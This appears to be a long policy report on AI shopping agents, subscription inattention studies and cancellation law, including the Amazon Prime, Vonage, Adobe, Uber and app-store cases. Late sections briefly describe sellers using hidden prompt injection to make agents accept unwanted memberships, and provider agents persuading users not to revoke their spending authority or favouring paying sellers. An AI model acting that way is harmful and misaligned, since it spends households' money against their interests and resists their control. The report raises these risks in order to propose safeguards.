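On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published principles for shopping with AI agents. The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026) quotes their report: "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests." The banks added that customers fear agents will buy the wrong thing or spend too much, and don't know who would help if something went wrong.

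The banks also warned that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. An agent could buy the right groceries at the best price but pay in a way that loses the household its refund rights. Banks earn money when people pay by card, so they have a stake in this, but the conflict they describe is real. The banks want companies to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction and to be more open about how agents make decisions.

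### Whether anyone can check

The main objection to relying on an agent's loyalty is that loyalty is hard to verify. The agent may buy the $18 detergent because the $16 bottle was out of stock, because the model is biased towards items at the top of the page, or because the shop paid for the sale. The purchase looks the same to the household in each case.

PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. AP2's signed records can show what information each participant received, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that they don't help when the agent buys something the user didn't approve.

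Ant International, Mastercard and Visa are working on shared "Know-Your-Agent" principles, which cover how companies enrol and identify agents, according to Electronic Payments International. Knowing whose agent is making a purchase doesn't establish whose interests it serves. Wagman wants such schemes to also check whether the agent used its authority as the user intended.

Disclosing commissions is the simplest response, but a notice won't protect the household if nobody reads it. Disclosure to an auditor could work better. Commissions appear in the provider's accounts, so an auditor can find them without understanding how the model chose the detergent. If the rule for human agents applied, a secret payment would be enough to prove a breach, without anyone having to show that the household overpaid.

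Auditors can also test the agent's choices. Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that show how each agent responds to position, price, ratings and labels, and Buecheler and colleagues have released their test for others to run on new models. To test for loyalty, an auditor could give an agent the same shopping task many times, with and without a payment from one seller to the agent's provider, and check that the payment doesn't change how often the agent chooses that seller.

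The auditor would need about 1,600 shopping trips in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55% at the usual 5% significance level. Software can easily make that many trips, but the household, with 27 grocery orders in 90 days, makes too few purchases to detect such a shift. The auditor would have to use ordinary accounts so that the provider couldn't recognise the test, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

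Better records would help with individual complaints. The six banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). To help show whether a purchase served the user's interest, the record should also list the main alternatives the agent found and their prices. Such a record would still miss some biased choices, because an agent can influence the result earlier through the questions it asks. If it asks about favourite brands and never about price, an expensive choice will look like what the user wanted.

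Escalation rules reduce how much anyone has to verify. Besides asking before non-refundable purchases, the agent could be required to ask before buying from any seller that pays its provider. The provider knows which sellers those are, so ordinary software could apply the rule without relying on the model's judgement. If so many sellers paid that every order triggered a prompt, the household would still learn that its provider makes money from those sellers.

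## Whether people notice and stop payments they no longer want

The household can cancel its $15 delivery membership at any time, but it will keep paying until somebody notices the charge and stops it. Until then, the legal right to stop a payment doesn't help, and a budget large enough to cover the charge won't block it.

Some people keep paying for a subscription because they have forgotten about it, some because they keep putting off cancelling, and others because they still want it. The bank statement looks the same in each case. A reminder is most useful to someone who has forgotten, while someone who is procrastinating needs a quicker way to cancel. An expiry date would help both, but it could cut off someone who wanted to continue.

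### When a new card forces a decision

When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the cardholder usually has to give each subscription seller the new details. For a short time, doing nothing ends the subscription instead of renewing it. If all subscribers wanted the service, nearly all would update their card details.

In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used card replacements to measure inattention. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular services, including entertainment, home security and newspapers, through the records of a large American card network. The services lost about 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month and about 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement.

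The researchers then fitted a model in which subscribers review a subscription only in some months. On average, subscribers had an 18% chance of reviewing it each month, which works out to about one review every five or six months. The chance ranged from 4.5% at one service to 50% at another. This inattention raised the sellers' revenue by 87% on average, compared with what it would have been if everyone had reviewed their subscriptions every month. At the service with the largest gain, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

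A second model, in which people pay attention every month but find cancelling a nuisance, fitted the data almost as well and gave an average revenue gain of 120%. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more than the nuisance of cancelling, but their data can't separate the two. In *Discussion*, his comments on the study, Strulov-Shlain points out that the right remedy depends on which it is.

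Some people who let a subscription lapse may have wanted to keep it. About 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more came back during the 25-month study. That figure covers every kind of lapse, though, and some of these people may have changed their minds.

In *Inactive Consumers in Subscription Markets* (2022), the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority found a similar pattern in payment data on 117,000 subscriptions to 1,225 services. People were 70% more likely to end a subscription if a card payment for it had failed. After 1,000 days, 14% of the subscriptions with a failed payment were still running, compared with 32% of the others. Lack of money could have caused both the failed payments and the cancellations, but when the authority surveyed consumers who had had a payment fail, only 7% blamed their finances, and the most common cause was an expired card.

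In the same survey, 22% of Danes said they had kept paying for subscriptions they no longer used, got too little value from their subscriptions, or both. An EU survey cited in Sveriges Konsumenter's *Are you sure you want to leave us* found that 37% of consumers frequently pay for inactive subscriptions. Surveys like these could easily understate the problem, since people can't report a charge they haven't noticed.

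### A newspaper that varied the default

Evidence from card replacement covers only people who have already subscribed. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) also covers people who could have subscribed but didn't. It reports an experiment on 1.4 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper in 2018. Each reader received a randomly assigned offer of a two- or four-week trial, either free or for €0.99. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The full price eventually reached €34.99 a month.

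Readers who saw the auto-renewing offer were 35% less likely to subscribe during the trial period. But for several months afterwards, this group had more paying subscribers, because those who had accepted the offer were slow to cancel. That lead had disappeared by the end of the first year. Over the whole study, 23% fewer readers in the auto-renewing group ever subscribed.

Miller and colleagues estimate that someone who no longer wanted the subscription had an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel it. Usage data suggest that most of these people didn't value the newspaper. More than half of those whose trial had renewed didn't visit the website in the following two weeks. Two weeks is a short period, but those who stayed after an auto-renewing trial also read 62% fewer pages than those who had actively renewed.

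The 85% includes both forgetting and procrastination. Readers had to cancel by phone, letter, email or contact page, and people often put off such tasks. In the researchers' model, cancelling itself costs only about €0.22, and most of the delay comes from "inaction", a term that covers both forgetting and putting things off.

The lower take-up of offers that renew automatically suggests that many people know they will be slow to cancel. In the model, roughly half of people are prone to inaction, and more than 80% of those are aware of it. Those who are aware protect themselves by turning these offers down.

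An agent could remove that protection. If the household's agent accepts a free trial, a person who knows they never cancel anything doesn't see the offer and can't refuse it. Forgetful people who used to avoid these contracts would end up with them. Requiring the agent to ask before starting any recurring charge would let them see the offer and decide.

The newspaper didn't clearly gain from auto-renewal either. Its revenue per reader was higher at first, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. The 87% gain that Einav and colleagues report assumes that auto-renewal doesn't change how many people sign up, so it probably overstates what sellers gain when customers foresee that they may keep paying for a subscription they no longer want.

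### Reminders and better default settings

If forgetting is the problem, a message at the right moment should help. The best evidence comes from bank overdrafts. In trials covering 1.1 million people in 2017 and 2018, two large British banks automatically enrolled randomly chosen customers in text alerts. Grubb, Nieboer and colleagues (2025), in *Sending out an SMS*, report that alerts sent as a customer went overdrawn, or as a payment was about to fail, cut charges by 17% to 19% for failed payments and overdrafts not agreed in advance, and by 4% to 8% for agreed overdrafts.

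The alerts worked because customers could still avoid the charge by adding money before the end of the day. Every ten alerts led to about five extra logins, and about a quarter of alerts prompted a transfer, averaging £465. Banks had earlier tried sending customers a yearly summary of their overdraft fees, which had no effect. Warnings sent when the balance fell below £50 or £100 produced no statistically significant savings beyond those from the later alerts.

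By early 2015, only 3% to 8% of customers had signed up for any alert, according to the FCA. When the banks in the trials enrolled people automatically, fewer than 10% opted out, and most of those who stayed enrolled said the alerts were helpful.

Even so, the alerts eliminated fewer than half of the overdrafts that customers could have avoided by using their savings or a cheaper credit card. A membership alert might do worse, because a $15 charge seems no more urgent this month than last, while someone about to pay an overdraft fee has a reason to act today. Sending the alert before the charge and including a button to cancel would help. If an alert came with every grocery order, though, people would probably learn to ignore it, as they learn to click through approval prompts.

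Changing the choices on a setup screen is another possible remedy, but it had disappointing results in a British credit card trial. Many cardholders set up an automatic payment of only the minimum due, which leaves them paying interest for years. Guttman-Kenney, Adams and colleagues (2024), in *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt*, tested a screen without this option in a trial covering 40,708 new cards.

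The screen reduced enrolment in automatic minimum payments from 36.9% to 9.6%, and after seven statements 23% fewer cardholders were paying exactly the minimum. But cardholders' debt hardly changed. The estimated effect was an increase of £4 on an average debt of almost £2,000, with a 95% confidence interval from a £30 decrease to a £38 increase.

Many cardholders chose a fixed payment barely above the minimum, or offset a higher automatic payment by paying less manually. Some set up no automatic payment, and missed payments rose by about 0.4 percentage points. Lack of cash explains the results best. Among cardholders whose bank accounts the researchers could see, half had almost no money in their accounts at some point in the 90 days before they opened the card. These people remembered their debt but couldn't afford to pay it off faster.

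A trial of spending controls for agents should therefore measure how much money people lose, since better-looking settings may not save them any. The first settings also matter because people tend to keep them. Of the people who saw the new screen and had a fixed payment by their second statement, 88% still had one at the seventh, and 97% of those hadn't changed the amount. A household that hastily accepts a $600 budget on the first day may well still have it a year later.

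### How much slow noticing costs

A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose the household no longer wants its membership, and after each payment there is a probability *q* that someone notices and cancels before the next one. The first unwanted payment always happens. The second happens only if nobody acted after the first, which has probability 1 − *q*, and payment number *k* happens with probability (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1). Adding these up without end gives the expected number of unwanted payments:

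1 + (1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + … = 1/*q*

If the permission expires after *T* payments, the sum stops there:

(1 − (1 − *q*)^*T*)/*q*

With *q* = 0.1, the household makes ten unwanted payments on average and loses $150. If the membership expires after three payments, the average falls to 2.71 payments and the loss to about $41. The table repeats this calculation for other values of *q*, taken from the two subscription studies.

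| Chance of noticing and cancelling after each payment | No expiry | Expiry after 12 payments | Expiry after 3 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% (least attentive of the ten services) | $333 | $142 | $43 |
| 10% (the household's example) | $150 | $108 | $41 |
| 15% (the newspaper) | $100 | $86 | $39 |
| 18% (average of the ten services) | $83 | $76 | $37 |
| 50% (most attentive of the ten services) | $30 | $30 | $26 |

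If the authority to make payments never expires, the loss depends heavily on how attentive people are. Expiry after three payments limits the loss to $45 even for someone who never looks at a statement, so attentiveness hardly matters. A yearly expiry helps people of average attentiveness much less.

Using an average also obscures the largest losses. Suppose half of all households notice with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.05. Putting the average of 0.275 into the formula gives a loss of about $55, but the attentive households lose $30 and the inattentive ones $300, so the true average is $165. Expiry after three payments reduces it to about $35, and nearly all of the saving goes to the inattentive households. Some people do seem much less attentive than others. In the American card data, people who had taken cash advances, which Einav and colleagues use as a sign of low financial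 sophistication, were slower to cancel.

*q* is fixed in the model, but sellers can influence it. *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats the length of a free trial mainly as a way for the seller to manage the customer's attention. A long trial gives people more time to forget that they signed up.

The model's $41 result also depends on expiry stopping the seller from charging, which the agent's own 90-day limit doesn't do. To get that result, the household needs an expiry date on the membership or on the payment token the shop stores.

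### What expiry costs

People forget to renew subscriptions as well as to cancel them. If a delivery membership lapses while a household still wants it, the next delivery costs extra and someone has to sign up again.

The model can include the cost of expiry to households that want their membership. Over a year of monthly payments, expiry after three payments reduces the expected loss on an unwanted membership from $108 to $41, a saving of $67. A household that wants its membership has to renew it three times in that year. Suppose each renewal takes $1 worth of effort, the household misses one renewal in five, and a missed renewal costs $10 in delivery fees and trouble. Expiry then costs that household 3 × ($1 + 0.2 × $10), or $9 a year.

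Expiry saves $67 on each unwanted membership and costs $9 on each wanted one, so it is worthwhile when more than about 12% of memberships are unwanted, which seems quite likely for things an agent signed up for. If a lapse cost $1,000, as it might with insurance, the threshold would be above 90%. An agent's authority to pay for home insurance should therefore continue by default, with a clear warning before each renewal, while a delivery membership can safely lapse.

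In the card trial, people who lost the easiest form of automatic payment missed more payments, but the increase was small and didn't lead to serious arrears.

Renewal can also be easy. The newspaper emailed readers about five days before a trial ended, and they could renew with one click because it already had their payment details. Einav and colleagues estimate that making subscribers choose actively every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue sellers get from inattention. They also suggest requiring an active choice only for accounts that have been dormant for a while, which would spare people who use the service every day.

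### Irregular purchases

The subscription studies concern one fixed charge that recurs every month. Most of the household agent's spending is different. Over 90 days, the statement lists 31 charges of various sizes, only three of them for the membership.

In some ways, irregular purchases are easier to notice than recurring ones. A garden chair arrives in a large box, while a membership delivers nothing visible, and after a few months a $15 charge from a familiar shop looks routine. People are also more likely to question an unexpected purchase.

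But people can also stop watching a bill that changes every month. *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (Sexton, 2015) compared changes in electricity use among customers of a South Carolina electricity company who switched to automatic payment with changes among customers who hadn't switched. Homes used 4.0% more electricity after switching, and businesses up to 8.1% more. Low-income customers whose payments the company evened out over the year used 6.7% more. Sexton suggests that people who don't look at their bills come to think electricity is cheaper than it is.

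The customers chose when to switch to automatic payment, so the comparison could be misleading if, for example, they tended to switch just as they bought an air conditioner. If the finding holds, cancellation can't fix the loss, because these customers wanted electricity and used more of it than they would have if they had seen the price. A 4% increase in the household's $440 of routine monthly groceries would be $17.60, which is more than the membership costs.

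Duke Today's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015) reports that Sexton's proposed remedy is to make customers open an email, visit a website or read a text message at least once a month before the payment goes through. For groceries, showing this month's total next to last month's would take even less effort and wouldn't delay an order.

Frequent purchases give people more chances to notice a repeated mistake. Suppose the agent overpays by 10%, or about $4.89, on each of the nine orders it places each month. If someone has a 10% chance of noticing after each order, there is a 61% chance that they notice within a month, and the expected loss before they do is $49. But few people would spot an extra $4.89 in a basket whose price changes every time. If the chance is 1%, the agent places an average of 100 bad orders before anyone notices, which takes 11 months and costs the household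 $489.

A strange purchase like the chair is therefore probably easier to notice than a fixed charge, while a slightly bad purchase is probably much harder to notice. An expiry date on the agent's authority doesn't help much with either, because the chair is a single purchase and a household that likes its agent will renew the authority without knowing that it has been overpaying.

### Letting an agent do the noticing

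An agent that can see the household's account could check every charge each month, a task people find tedious. It also has information that the household lacks. If the shop normally charges $6 for delivery, the membership pays for itself only in months with at least three deliveries, and the agent can count those because it placed the orders.

What happens after the agent flags an unwanted membership matters more than how well it spots one. Suppose it flags 95% of them, and the household acts on a quarter of its messages, the rate at which overdraft alerts led to a transfer. Together with the household's own 10% chance of noticing, this raises *q* to about 0.31 and cuts the expected loss from $150 to $48. If the agent can cancel without asking, *q* rises to about 0.96 and the loss falls to $16, barely more than one payment. The $48 estimate may be too low, because a person who ignores one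 message is likely to ignore the next.

An agent that cancels payments without asking will sometimes be wrong about what people want. A household may leave a membership unused all summer but keep it because they rely on it before Christmas. The cost of a lapse is again a good guide to when the agent should ask. It could cancel anything that the household can rejoin the next day at the same price, but ask before ending insurance or giving up a discount that new customers can't get.

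If cancelling takes a phone call or a maze of web pages, however, noticing is only the beginning.

The agent that bought the membership also has a conflict of interest when it judges whether the purchase was a good idea, particularly if the shop pays the agent's provider. The bank would be a better reviewer, as would a separate agent with permission to read the account and cancel but not to buy. Companies already offer to find and cancel unwanted subscriptions, although Einav and colleagues observe that they sell this service by subscription.

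### A trial that separates the reasons

A randomised trial could measure forgetting, procrastination and the wish to continue separately. Researchers would recruit households as in the proposed trial of approval prompts, and have each household's agent start two $15 memberships. One would be useless to the household. The other would save it more than $15 a month. The researchers would refund the useless one at the end, and they would randomly assign the households to five groups:

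- The first would receive no messages.
- A second group would get a message before each charge, with no link.
- A third would get the same message with a button that cancels immediately.
- In the fourth, both memberships would end after three payments unless the household renewed them with one click.
- In the last, the agent would review both memberships every month and cancel any that it judged useless.

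If many more people cancel after the plain message than after no message, they had forgotten about the membership. Any further rise when the button is added measures the effect of procrastination and hassle. People who keep the useless membership even with the button either want it for reasons the researchers missed or aren't reading the messages. A short interview could show which. The useful membership shows how many unwanted lapses each remedy causes.

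To compare fixed and irregular charges, the researchers could scatter unneeded items, totaling the same $15 a month, through the grocery orders of some additional households and record how long each household takes to complain.

About 260 households per group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a rise in *q* from 0.10 to 0.15 after three payments, at the usual 5% significance level. It should run for a year, since attention may fade as the charges become familiar. If a plain message stops most of the waste, agents could safely hold long-lasting authority as long as banks send such messages by default. If only expiry stops it, permissions for recurring charges should be short-lived unless a lapse would be expensive. If the agent cancels the useless membership and keeps the useful one, households could do without most of the renewals.

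## Whether sellers and platforms make refusing and cancelling hard

When someone in the household notices the $15 membership and decides to end it, the shop still controls how cancelling works, and it earns another $15 for every month the membership continues. American enforcement cases show what large companies have done in that position. Some involve children who spent money from their parents' accounts, which makes those cases the nearest thing to a precedent for AI agents.

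### What American law requires

The main federal law on negative options is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), which Congress passed in 2010. An online seller can't charge a customer through a negative option unless it:

1. discloses all the material terms clearly and conspicuously before it obtains the customer's billing information;
2. obtains the customer's express informed consent before charging them;
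3. provides a simple way to stop recurring charges.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA). The Act requires sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges but doesn't define "simple", so companies and the FTC argue about how many clicks cancelling may take. It also requires sellers to disclose the terms before they obtain the customer's billing information. That timing is awkward for agents, because a shop that stores the household's card has the billing information long before it offers the agent a membership.

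### Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the FTC sued Amazon over Prime, its membership program, which costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC accused the company of making Prime hard to leave and of "duping millions of consumers into unknowingly enrolling" (JURIST, *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*, 2025).

The FTC's complaint describes an offer that appeared partway through checkout. A large button promised free, fast delivery, and pressing it also started a Prime membership that renewed automatically. To refuse, shoppers had to find a smaller text link, worded as if they were turning down free delivery. The price and the renewal terms were in small print elsewhere on the page.

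Amazon's staff called the process for cancelling Prime "Iliad", after Homer's long poem. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and 15 options, whereas joining took one or two clicks. Subscribers had to find the process, then go through a page about the benefits they would lose and another offering different plans, and could end the membership only on the last page. Amazon simplified the process for at least some subscribers in April 2023, two months before the FTC sued.

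No single step was difficult, but if 5% of people gave up or took a wrong turn at each of the six clicks, about a quarter of those who tried to cancel would still be members (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

The FTC also obtained internal messages, including one that described driving subscriptions as "a bit of a shady world" and another that called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer". The FTC picked these phrases from a huge number of documents, so they show only that some employees saw a problem. Its allegation that managers rejected or delayed clearer pages because those pages reduced sign-ups is more informative. If fewer people sign up when a page is clearer, some of the earlier sign-ups probably depended on confusion, although the clearer page might also just be a weaker advertisement.

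On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. He left a jury to decide whether customers had consented and whether cancelling was simple. Amazon settled on 25 September, before the jury had decided either question. It was the second day of a trial that the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) says was expected to last 30 days.

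Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion to customers. About 35 million people were eligible, according to Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*. Some people who had joined Prime through certain offers between June 2019 and June 2025 and then used few of the benefits would get up to $51 automatically. Others, including people who had tried to cancel and failed, would have to file a claim.

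According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the order also requires a clear button for declining Prime, prominent disclosure of the terms, and a cancellation process similar to the one for joining. The cancellation process "must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming", as quoted in FOX 13's *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*.

Amazon admitted no wrongdoing and said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). It also said that the sign-up and cancellation process required by the settlement largely matched what it had used for several years (California Insider, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*). The settlement therefore doesn't establish that Iliad was illegal. Companies also settle cases they might have won, and Amazon may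 have preferred a known cost to a month of testimony about its emails.

It is also unclear whether the penalty made the practice unprofitable. The $2.5 billion settlement, which Inside Retail notes is equal to 33 hours of Amazon's sales, comes to about $71 per eligible customer, or less than five monthly Prime payments. A customer with a 15% chance of cancelling after each unwanted payment, the rate in the European newspaper experiment, would make nearly seven payments on average. Many of the eligible customers did want Prime, and Amazon had costs in serving them, so this doesn't prove that Amazon profited. But a company making the same calculation in advance might well decide to take the risk.

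### Vonage, Adobe and Uber

According to the FTC, the internet phone company Vonage let people sign up online but required them to cancel by phone with a "retention" agent. The number was hard to find and the lines had limited hours. Some customers faced unexpected fees, and some kept getting bills after they thought they had cancelled.

Adobe sold a yearly plan with monthly payments. Customers who cancelled in the first year owed half of the remaining payments, and the US government alleged that Adobe hid this fee from them at sign-up. A customer who left a $60-a-month plan after four months would owe $240.

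The FTC sued Uber in April 2025 over Uber One, a membership that offers discounts on rides and deliveries. The agency alleged that cancelling could take as many as 23 screens and 32 actions. Uber replied that most people can cancel in the app in 20 seconds or less. Both claims could be true if cancelling is quick for most members but takes much longer for those who try just before a renewal.

| Company | Main obstacle to cancelling | Outcome |
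|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Prime) | Several pages of offers and warnings | $2.5 billion settlement in 2025, no admission |
| Vonage | A phone call to a retention agent | $100 million settlement in 2022 |
| Adobe | An early termination fee | $75 million payment and $75 million in free services in a 2026 settlement, no admission |
| Uber | Up to 23 screens, allegedly | Uber disputes the claims; about 20 states joined the suit in December 2025 |

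The FTC chooses whom to sue, so these cases can't show how common such obstacles are, but they are examples of what an AI agent would have to get past. An agent could click through Amazon's pages faster than a person, and it might be able to make Vonage's phone call. The only thing it could do about Adobe's fee is notice it before signing up.

### Children and the 15-minute window

In the early 2010s, many parents found large charges on their accounts from games their children had played on phones and tablets. The children had bought virtual items using payment details the app store already held. Individual items in Apple's store cost between 99 cents and $99.99.

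Apple asked for a password, but entering it once allowed unlimited purchases for 15 minutes. A parent might type it to approve one item and hand back the tablet, without knowing the child could keep buying. One girl spent $2,600 in the game Tap Pet Hotel. In January 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million and to obtain express informed consent before charging for items in apps. If customers consented to future charges, Apple also had to let them withdraw that consent at any time.

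Google settled a similar case that September for at least $19 million. At first its store let children buy items in apps without a password. It later added a password box that didn't mention the charge, and entering the password allowed further purchases for 30 minutes without entering it again.

Amazon's case is the strongest precedent of the three because Amazon fought it. Its app store had also started without requiring passwords for these purchases, and an employee wrote that the situation was "near house on fire". In April 2016 a federal judge found Amazon liable for billing parents without their consent. He applied the FTC's general test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm, consumers can't reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. More than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds.

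Designers of agent wallets could easily repeat Apple's mistake. Suppose the user approves the $62.40 basket with a fingerprint, and the wallet stays unlocked for 15 minutes to save them further prompts. By approving one purchase, the user has unknowingly allowed the agent to make others during those 15 minutes. A deceived agent could spend the household's whole $600 monthly budget in that time, or far more if nobody had set a budget.

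The comparison is imperfect because the children had no authority to spend, whereas the household has given its agent some. The cases are therefore most useful when a company treats a narrow approval as a broad one, and much less useful when the agent buys a garden chair that the household's limits allowed.

Joshua Wright, an FTC commissioner, dissented in the Apple case. He argued that only a tiny share of customers had complained and that most benefited from not retyping their passwords. But Apple could have kept much of that convenience by telling parents about the window in which purchases needed no password. A wallet designer could likewise tell users about any such window.

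### The law in December 2026

The FTC tried to make ROSCA's requirement of "simple" cancellation more concrete with its 2024 click-to-cancel rule, which required cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up. According to the law firm Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026), the rule also required clear disclosure and express informed consent.

A federal appeals court struck down the FTC's click-to-cancel rule in July 2025, shortly before its main requirements were due to take effect. It did so because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of the rule's effects, as Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur* explains. A rule from 1973 is back in force, but it covers only plans such as book clubs, in which the seller ships an item unless the customer rejects it in time.

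On 11 March 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on a new rule, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026). In *I'm not dead yet*, another firm, BCLP, expects the process to take years. ROSCA still applies, as do a federal telemarketing rule and the laws of roughly 30 states. California, for instance, requires sellers to let people who signed up online cancel online, and to send subscribers a yearly reminder.

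Britain is closer to new subscription rules, with draft regulations under a 2024 Act due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if Parliament approves them. The start date was delayed from spring 2026 to spring 2027, then brought forward to January, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Consumer Law Revolution continues* (2026). Mann (2026) reports in *UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’* that sellers will have to give clearer information before sign-up, send regular reminders and make leaving easier. Customers will also get 14 days to cancel after a trial or a long contract renews.

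Consumers can't waive the 14-day right to cancel after a trial, and those who use it get a proportionate refund, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *Enforcement delay and waiver dismay*. Sellers had warned that people would "binge and cancel", but the government decided that consumer protection mattered more. An agent that checks a household's subscriptions every 30 days would catch the 14-day window only about half the time, so it should check at least every two weeks.

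The rules won't cover contracts made before they start, including any membership an agent opens this month. They also exclude utilities, financial services, telecoms and some cultural memberships, according to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*.

Mann cites a government estimate that British consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want, at about £14 a month per subscription. That implies around 9.5 million unwanted subscriptions, or 6% of the country's 155 million. Most people evidently want most of what they subscribe to, so rules that make cancelling easier are less disruptive than those that end every subscription by default.

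According to Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series*, EU consumers generally have 14 days to withdraw from an online contract, and making cancellation difficult may already count as an unfair practice. The European Consumer Centres Network (ECC-Net, 2026) notes that Germany and France require a cancel button. A recent EU directive adds an online withdrawal function, but this helps only during the withdrawal period, and a forgotten subscription usually lasts longer.

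On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, it would put a termination button on every online subscription, require renewal reminders and keep a right to reach a human. Under Article 20, a free trial could become a paid contract only if the customer received a reminder and then actively accepted, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid*. If the customer did nothing, the trial would end without charge.

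The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for the most widespread violations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For a company with Amazon's sales in 2025, the maximum would be about $40 billion, 16 times the Prime settlement. But the European Parliament and the Council can still change the text, and it would not apply until 12 months after entering into force.

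### When an agent accepts the trial

Amazon's checkout offer relied partly on size and colour, which might affect an agent less than a person, because an agent that reads the page's text can read the small print as easily as the large button. The wording may still affect the agent if the household has told it to keep delivery costs down, because a button offering free delivery appears to do that.

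A seller could even use prompt injection, hiding instructions to the agent in text that people never see. Rules against deceiving consumers might not cover this. The EU proposal prohibits interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", and the seller could argue that it deceived no consumer because none saw the text. A regulator could answer that the proposal also covers interfaces that distort consumers' economic behaviour in other ways, which seems to include signing a household up for an unwanted membership on its card.

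As under Regulation E, it is unclear whether the agent's click counts as the household's consent. If it does, the seller has met ROSCA's consent requirement without informing anyone in the household. The EU's stricter rule on trials could fail in the same way, because the shop could send its reminder to the agent, which might accept the paid plan within seconds.

Lawyers had noticed this gap before the Commission published its proposal. The law firm Osborne Clarke observed that EU rules didn't explicitly mention using AI tools to conclude or manage contracts. Mondaq's commentary *The Digital Fairness Act* warned that current law couldn't resolve the questions of consent and liability that agents raise. The proposal includes rules for AI agents that act for consumers, according to *Navigating the EU’s Digital Fairness Act* by the law firm Freshfields. For trials, the simplest rule would require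 a person to accept unless the household had specifically allowed its agent to start recurring charges.

### When the provider is hard to leave

The agent's provider may also profit from its continuing permission to spend, through a subscription fee or a commission on purchases. It could then copy Amazon's methods and hide the option to disconnect a card several menus deep, or surround it with warnings about everything the agent will stop doing.

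The assistant could also act as a more persuasive version of Vonage's retention agent. A person who tells it to stop buying things might get a friendly conversation about how much it has saved them, from software that has data on their habits and can continue indefinitely. The control for ending the agent's authority should therefore sit outside the agent, for example in the wallet, so that the person can use it without a discussion.

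A provider can make leaving hard without using tricks. The agent may hold the only complete list of the memberships it has opened, so a household that disconnects it could lose track of charges that will continue. A provider should have to give every user who leaves that list, with the renewal dates.

ROSCA would cover the provider's own subscription fee. It fits less well if the agent is free and spends money only at shops, because the provider isn't selling the household anything that continues unless the household objects. The FTC would probably have to use its general power against unfair practices, as it did with app stores. Apple's promise to let customers withdraw consent to future charges at any time would be a good model for the remedy.

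In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the EU's plan to ban companies from deliberately making it complicated to refuse, but objects that the proposal still leaves too much for users to do. Her main example is addictive features, which companies could leave on if they provided an off switch. The same criticism applies to agents, because a provider could comply with a rule about off switches while turning on standing authority to spend by default, and most people would leave it on.

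### When the shop refuses the agent's cancellation

A seller that blocks agents from buying, as Amazon has moved to do with Muse, will presumably block them from cancelling too. A seller that lets agents buy could still keep them from cancelling, for example because it might require proof that the visitor is human or a call from the account holder.

Some of these checks are reasonable. A former partner could use an agent to cancel someone's home insurance, and the owner might find out only after a fire. To prevent this, the insurer could ask for a signed instruction that names the policy, or message the account holder and wait a day before cancelling. A delivery membership doesn't need such a strict check.

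The Prime order requires cancelling to resemble joining. By the same principle, a shop that let an agent open a membership should let an agent with the same permission close it. The order binds only Amazon and was not written with agents in mind, but lawmakers could adopt the principle without deciding how many clicks count as simple. The principle would also be easy to enforce, since the shop's records would show who opened the membership.

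If the shop still refuses, the household can ask its bank to stop the payments where the law gives it that right. But the contract may continue, and the shop could claim the household still owes the money. A right to reach a human would help an agent that gets stuck, as long as the agent can hand the problem to its user. This right would do harm if sellers treated it as permission to insist on dealing with a human every time.

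### If cancelling becomes cheap

The strongest reason for optimism is that most of these obstacles work by wasting people's time. An agent can click through 23 screens or wait on hold for an hour without giving up, and it won't put the job off until next month. If most customers had agents like this, a long cancellation process would earn the seller little and still cost money to build and defend in court.

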